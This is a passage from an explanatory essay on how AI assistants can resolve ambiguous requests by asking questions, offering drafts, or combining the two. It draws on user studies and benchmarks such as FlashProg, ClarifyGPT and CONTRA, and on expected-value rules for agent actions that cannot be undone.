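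Users could ask for changes after seeing both documents, and in 36 cases they did. They then preferred the version that had started from their answers by 18 to 13, with 5 undecided. When asked which was more useful as it stood, they split 13 to 12, with 11 undecided. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Some users said the two documents had become more alike, which suggests that users who are willing to revise can get a similar document without answering questions first, though they have to read more text. Others found revising frustrating and couldn't get the document they had in mind.

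In the survey at the end, 74 per cent of 65 users agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in ways they hadn't before. One said that the questions would have been valuable even for someone writing the letter alone. So a question such as "What do you want your colleague to feel when they read this?" might help a person like Tom form a preference, just as examples can. But the survey leaves out people who quit early, and users abandoned 14 of the 89 requests.

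Tix also changed how users judged the documents. In the pilot, users saw the two documents on separate screens and rated each one, while in the main study they saw them side by side and said which they preferred. In a dissertation covering both experiments, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) concludes that asking questions has clear benefits but helps some users more than others.

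Neither Tix nor Li and colleagues compared answering questions with choosing between whole drafts. Mikaël Mayer and colleagues came closer in 2015 with FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text, but its tasks had correct answers.

### Which conditions favour which kind of reply?

Comparisons can be more reliable than stated answers partly because fewer steps can go wrong. With a stated answer, the user must answer accurately, and the assistant must turn the answer into the text the user had in mind. Suppose there are two possible messages, the user answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the assistant interprets the answer correctly 85 per cent of the time. The user then gets the right message about 78 per cent of the time, including the rare cases where two mistakes cancel out. Picking between the two finished messages involves only one step, so it is more reliable if the user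 picks correctly more than 78 per cent of the time.

The second step, interpreting the answer, is unlikely to go wrong for features that are easy to name, such as the language of the message. Expertise mostly helps with the first step, although experts also give more precise answers, which are easier to interpret.

Features that depend on one another cause a different problem. Suppose a user likes jokes in warm messages and hates them in formal ones:

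| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 5 | 1 |
| Warm | 6 | 9 |

Whether the user wants a joke depends on whether the message is warm. On average, jokes make the message slightly worse (5 against 5.5), so a user who is asked "Do you want a joke?" and answers in general terms will say no. An assistant that also learns that the user likes warmth will then write the warm message without a joke, which is worth 6. If the drafts had included the warm message with a joke, worth 9, the user would have picked it. The self-explicated formula has the same weakness as these questions, because it values each feature separately.

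An assistant can get around this by asking about tone first and then asking, "In a warm message, would you like a joke?" That works for two features, but five features form ten pairs in which one feature might affect the other, and the assistant would have to guess which pairs matter. A user reading a finished draft sees all the combinations at once, without needing to know they exist. This is probably the strongest reason to use drafts for creative work, although it rests on arithmetic, not on a trial with users.

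The remaining condition is how noisy each kind of reply is, and an assistant can partly measure this. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few replies of each kind where the right answer is known, then using whichever method has low enough noise. Taste has no answer key, but an assistant can check whether people agree with themselves. If a user makes the right choice between two options with probability p each time, and the mistakes are independent, two replies to the same choice will agree with probability

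p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 82 per cent implies that p is 0.9, and agreement of 68 per cent implies that it is 0.8. A company could repeat some questions and some pairs of drafts with a sample of users a few days later, then compare the agreement rate for questions with the rate for drafts. It should reverse the order of the drafts and of the answer options the second time, because otherwise someone who always picks the first would appear perfectly reliable.

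## How can drafts and questions be combined?

An assistant can combine the two methods by asking a question whose possible answers are small pieces of finished work. The user then compares real outputs but reads only a few words. FlashProg, the data-extraction tool from 2015, worked this way, and its developers tested the idea on people.

FlashProg relies on programming by example, in which a user demonstrates a task a few times and the software writes a program to do the rest. To list every author in a bibliography, for instance, the user highlights a name or two. The difficulty is that a few highlights can fit a vast number of programs, sometimes around 10³⁰, and those programs disagree about the rest of the document. Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, gave users two ways to settle the matter. One was browsing: a panel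 described the highest-ranked program in plain English and listed up to five alternatives for each part of it. The other was a question, which the software built like this:

1. The user highlights some examples of the text to extract.
2. The software finds the programs that fit these examples and ranks them by how likely the user is to want them.
3. It swaps parts of the top program for high-ranking alternatives, which gives ten rival programs.
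4. It runs the top program and its rivals on the user's own document and looks for the first place where the top program and a rival disagree.
5. It shows both results and asks which the user wants highlighted, with "nothing" as a third answer.
6. The answer becomes a new example, and the software returns to step 2. "Nothing" marks both results as wrong.

In the bibliography, one question was whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Every answer rules out some programs, so the questions eventually stop, and participants in the trial never needed more than five rounds for one type of data. If the right result is missing from the options, the user can highlight it by hand.

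The trial had 29 participants, and all but one had some programming experience. They extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. Each did one task with the basic interface, one with browsing added and one with questions added.

| | Questions | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in errors against the basic interface | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
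| Participants who used the feature | 93% | 45% |

Errors did not differ significantly between questions and browsing, and neither changed the completion time significantly. The benefit of browsing is less certain than that of questions, and it may not come from browsing itself, since more than half the participants never used the panel. Mayer and colleagues suggest that having it open made people look at the screen for longer. Over 50 other people quit the study before the end, so the ratings come from the more patient participants.

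FlashProg's question is a choice between two small outputs, with a button for rejecting both, so the trial doesn't show that questions work better than options. In the browsing panel, people had to judge a description of a rule. The result fits the view that people find it easier to judge an output than a description, but it can't confirm this, because the questions also appeared automatically, while users had to look for the alternatives in the panel.

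### Asking about the difference that matters most

FlashProg asks about the first disagreement it finds, which may not be the most useful one. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, worked out a better rule. If each candidate program gives a definite answer to a question, then

uncertainty after the answer = uncertainty before − uncertainty about the answer

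So the software should ask about the case whose answer it can least predict. With ten equally likely candidates, a question that splits them five to five yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them nine to one yields only 0.47 bits. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally hard, so Tiwari and colleagues choose one question at a time and stop when little uncertainty remains.

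A language model can supply the candidates. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this for short programming requests such as "sort a list", which doesn't say whether the order should be ascending or descending. It samples several programs and runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs match, it delivers one without asking anything. If they differ, it groups the programs by behaviour, takes one from each group, and has the model compare them and write questions about the differences for the user, who doesn't see these programs.

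On a benchmark of 427 problems, the system classified 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten participants answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0 to 80.8 per cent. Another tool, which asked questions about every request, reached 73.8 per cent. However, the participants were looking up the answers in the tests that the finished program had to pass, which included the expected outputs. The result therefore shows that the questions were about the right things, but not that ordinary users could have answered them.

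*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) adds a way to choose between questions. The model writes candidate solutions and a handful of possible questions, works out what answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. In an animal-guessing game, this method found the right animal in fewer rounds than having the model just think of a good question. The gain was smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and may be smaller still with current models.

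In Kobalczyk and colleagues' analysis, the most informative question about eight equally likely candidates is "Which of these eight?", which yields 3 bits. Asking it means showing the user eight drafts. They reject this question because the user would have to examine every candidate, and prefer questions with a few possible answers. Three yes-or-no questions in a row could also yield 3 bits, and the user would have no drafts to read but would have to reply two more times.

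An even split isn't always worth asking about, though. Suppose an assistant privately writes eight versions of the wedding message. Four begin "Thank you for the invitation" and four begin "Thanks for the invitation". Six of the eight leave out the reason, and two include it. The opening divides the drafts more evenly, but hardly anyone minds which version they get. If the wrong opening makes the message 0.1 points worse for the user and the wrong decision about the reason makes it 3 points worse, then asking about the opening avoids an average loss of 0.05 points and asking about the reason avoids 0.75, so the assistant should ask about the reason.

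### When every candidate makes the same guess

That calculation treats two drafts out of eight as a 25 per cent chance that the user wants to give a reason. But the proportion reflects what the model tends to write, which may differ from what the user wants. In the animal game, treating all candidates as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's probabilities.

In the worst case, all eight drafts make the same choice, so there is no disagreement to prompt a question. Richter and Papadakis, cited in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), found that models given an underspecified programming request tend to settle on one interpretation and repeat it. On one benchmark, the repeated interpretation was wrong for 18 to 32 per cent of tasks. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) advises developers to treat disagreement between candidate programs as a warning that the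 request is unclear. This advice is sound, but agreement between drafts doesn't prove that the request is clear.

Using several models helps somewhat in identifying ambiguous requests. *CLAIM* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison on a benchmark where 88 per cent of requests needed clarification. Repeated samples from one model flagged 34 per cent of requests as ambiguous, while one sample from each of several models flagged 73 per cent. On the other two benchmarks, however, the group of models flagged more requests than needed clarification (78 per cent against 62, and 61 against 50). These totals don't measure how often either method flagged the right requests.

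Another remedy is to list the open points before writing any candidates. Listing them is easy, but the list is usually so long that asking the user about every point would waste their time. Mitsui had a model look for gaps in requests that each contained one planted ambiguity. The model found the planted ambiguity in all 30 reviews, but a typical review listed seven points.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters such a list of questions by testing whether different answers lead to programs with different outputs. It first drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of the programs for the other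 agree on a different one. Requiring a majority guards against mistaking a bug in one program for a real difference, which leads *ClarifyGPT* to ask unnecessary questions.

The researchers tested this on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming requests with known gaps. Each method could ask up to five questions per request. These are averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

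| Method | Questions asked that were needed | Needed questions that were asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews the decision | 33% | 24% |
| *ClarifyGPT* | 17% | 28% |
| *CONTRA* | 45% | 38% |

On their own, the models mostly asked too few questions. GPT-5.5 asked only 15 per cent of the needed questions, although 59 per cent of those it asked were needed. *CONTRA* did better than the other methods on both measures, but it still missed more than 60 per cent of the needed questions, and over half of the questions it asked were not on the benchmark's list. The benchmark supplied the answers, so Fang and colleagues did not test whether people could answer the questions.

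An assistant could apply the same filter to letters by writing a sentence or two for each possible answer and dropping the question if the results read alike. It would drop "Should the message sound sincere?", for example, because every draft would be meant to sound sincere. A computer can check whether two programs give the same output, but judging whether two sentences differ in a way that matters takes a reader, or another model standing in for one.

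Mitsui builds its question from the results of two draft programs. If a request for the volume of a sphere doesn't say what to do with a negative radius, the system writes two throwaway programs that differ on that point, runs both on a negative number and asks the user to pick one of the results. It stores the chosen result with its input as an example that later programs have to match. In a test with 40 planted ambiguities, the stored example captured the intended decision in 85 per cent of cases with one model and 90 per cent with another. Mitsui tested whether software can construct and use such examples, but not how well people choose between them.

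Storing the example alongside the rule could also help with taste. In Mitsui's tests, models that broke a rule written in words did so because it left open which cases it covered. "Keep it warm" has the same problem, since it's unclear whether it applies to a letter of complaint. A stored pair of sentences, with a note of the message they came from, at least preserves what the user was judging.

### Four combinations for one message

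For the wedding message, there are at least four ways to mix the two methods:

| Combination | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Question with excerpts | "I regret that I cannot attend", "Sadly I can't make it", or neither? |
| One draft with marked assumptions | Draft C, with a note: "I left out the reason. Add one?" |
| Broad question, then variants | "Do you want to give a reason?", then drafts A and C if the answer is no |
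| Pick, then edit or critique | Drafts A and C, then a box for changes such as "like this, but calmer" |

The question with excerpts comes closest to FlashProg. Its main advantage is that it takes less time to read. Two 12-word excerpts take about six seconds, compared with 100 seconds for two 200-word letters. It also doesn't rely on the user and the assistant meaning the same thing by "formal" and "warm". But an excerpt reveals less about a letter than a highlighted name does about a program. Choosing "C. D. Richards" settles how FlashProg should treat that name, whereas the user can't judge from one pleasant sentence how a letter will read after five more like it, or whether it is too long. The assistant should at least take its excerpts from drafts it is ready to deliver, so that the letter matches the sentence the user liked.

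A draft with marked assumptions suits the way models already behave. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models nearly always answered ambiguous questions directly instead of asking for clarification. Marking the assumptions keeps the direct answer but lets the user see what the model assumed. A user who agrees with the assumptions reads only one draft and a short note, so this combination takes the user the least effort when the assistant usually guesses well.

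However, this depends on the user noticing the note and acting on it. FlashProg's browsing panel had a similar design, with one result and a list of alternatives for each part. Of the 13 participants who used the panel, nine did not report trying the alternatives, and one said it wasn't clear how to change the program. A note like "Add a reason?" is much easier to understand than part of a program, so users would probably be more likely to act on it. Even so, an assistant shouldn't assume that users approve of every guess they leave unchanged, and it can mark only the guesses it can identify.

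Changing one assumption at a time can also miss a good combination. Suppose the user who likes jokes only in warm messages slightly prefers a formal message to a warm one when neither has a joke. If they start from the formal draft and try a warm tone and a joke separately, they will find both versions worse and never see the warm message with a joke. Including that message as a second complete draft would avoid this.

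Asking a broad question before offering drafts leaves the user fewer to read. For example, once the user has said whether to give a reason, the assistant can leave out two of the four wedding messages. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with a chatbot for booking cinema tickets. At each stage, such as choosing a cinema, the chatbot asks about the user's preferences and hides the on-screen options that break a firm requirement. It can also sort the remaining options, add details such as the distance, or highlight a good match. It records a preference as firm when the user says something like "must" or "only", and treats unclear cases as flexible.

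In a trial with 33 people, bookings made with this chatbot left fewer firm requirements unmet than bookings made with a version that only gave advice in the chat. The success rate and the time taken did not differ significantly. The researchers gave participants their requirements, such as a child-friendly film on Saturday for three people, so participants had no preferences to discover. The result supports using answers to organise a set of options, but it doesn't show that asking first helps someone like Tom, who can't yet say what he wants.

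The distinction between firm and flexible preferences is also useful for drafts, because an early answer can rule out the draft the user would have liked best without them ever knowing. If the user firmly says "no reason", the assistant can drop every draft that gives a reason. An answer like "warm, I think" leaves room for other tones, so the assistant would do better to write two warm drafts and one formal one.

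Asking first may also make people too confident in the response that follows. In Zheng and colleagues' study of planted mistakes, participants who had answered questions reported an average confidence of 78 out of 100 in correct responses, compared with 70 for those who had not. For responses with a mistake, the averages were 63 and 57. Showing variants after the question might reduce this overconfidence by giving users something to compare.

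If users pick a draft and then edit or critique it, the first drafts only have to be close enough to react to. Two drafts may then be as good as four, and users can ask for something that no draft contained, such as the lunch to celebrate. An edit is precise but takes effort, and the assistant can struggle to tell what it implies about the rest of the text. A critique can be a single word, such as "calmer", but the assistant has to interpret it, and the user has to read the new version, which may have lost a sentence they liked. Showing only the sentences that changed would save most of the rereading and make such losses visible.

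### Work that an agent can undo

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. An agent with access to the user's email can safely save four versions of the wedding message as drafts and delete three later, but it can't send all four and let the user choose afterwards.

REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method for deciding whether to ask, distinguishes actions the user can correct from final ones. The value of a correctable action is its immediate reward plus the expected benefit of trying again after the correction, minus a penalty for the correction. The value of a final action is only its immediate reward.

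Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the user doesn't want to give a reason. The right message is worth 10 points, asking costs half a point, and correcting a saved draft costs 1 point. Sending a colleague a reason that the user wanted to keep private, or leaving out one they wanted to give, is worth −20:

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Saves a draft without asking | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 |
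| Asks, then writes or sends | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Sends without asking | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.0 |

With these numbers, the agent should save a draft without asking if it is more than 50 per cent sure, but send one without asking only if it is more than about 98 per cent sure. If its confidence falls between these thresholds, it should save a draft and ask before sending it.

After the user picks a draft, the agent needs a separate confirmation before sending it, unless the button they pressed clearly says "Send this one". The user may still want to change the draft or send nothing until tomorrow.

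Variants are still useful for planning actions that can't be undone. An agent booking a trip can show three itineraries, each a few lines long, and buy nothing until the user chooses one. This takes far less computing than carrying out three complete tasks. But some problems may appear only when the agent carries out the plan, such as a hotel that turns out to be full. If the replacement hotel changes something the user cared about, the agent has to ask again.

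Many actions are harder to undo than a saved draft but easier to undo than a sent email. Fang and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption in a program becomes harder to correct as developers build on it. A developer can change the layout of a web page in an hour on the first day, but the change may take longer once 30 other pages have copied it. So even when a choice is easy to reverse at first, the agent should raise it before starting work that depends on it.

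More time to think won't necessarily make an agent ask when it needs to. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning agents asked for clarification less often when they reasoned more. The study used simulated users, but the finding is a reason to have explicit rules about which actions need an answer from the user first.

### How users want to be consulted

People also differ in how much consultation they want. Among the 29 participants who finished the FlashProg trial, 15 rated the questions more useful than browsing and four rated them less useful. Ratings of browsing varied more than ratings of questions, and one participant said she "absolutely loved" a feature of the panel that most people had ignored. The way of communicating also matters, since in the cinema trial, speaking to the chatbot instead of typing could make people more actively engaged but could also add to the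 mental burden of the task.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences in more detail. It defines 14 aspects of how a user might want to work with an agent, such as how often the agent should ask for confirmation, how fast it should move and how it should handle errors. Each aspect has two or three settings, for a total of 31. Simulated users reveal a setting through their behaviour without stating it. For example, a user who prefers a fast pace may give the whole task in one short message.

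Agents that took these preferences into account scored an average of 7.6 per cent higher on user experience. The gain was about 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2. Language models gave the scores, which agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings. Because Li and colleagues assigned the preferences themselves, the test shows that agents can benefit from adapting to them, but not how common each preference is among real people.

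An assistant can pick up similar hints from real users. Someone who answers three questions in a row with "you decide" probably wants fewer questions, and someone who always takes the first draft within two seconds probably isn't reading the others. The assistant can then send a single draft with its assumptions marked. But a user who dislikes questions about tone may still want to be asked before an email goes out, so the assistant should learn the two preferences separately.
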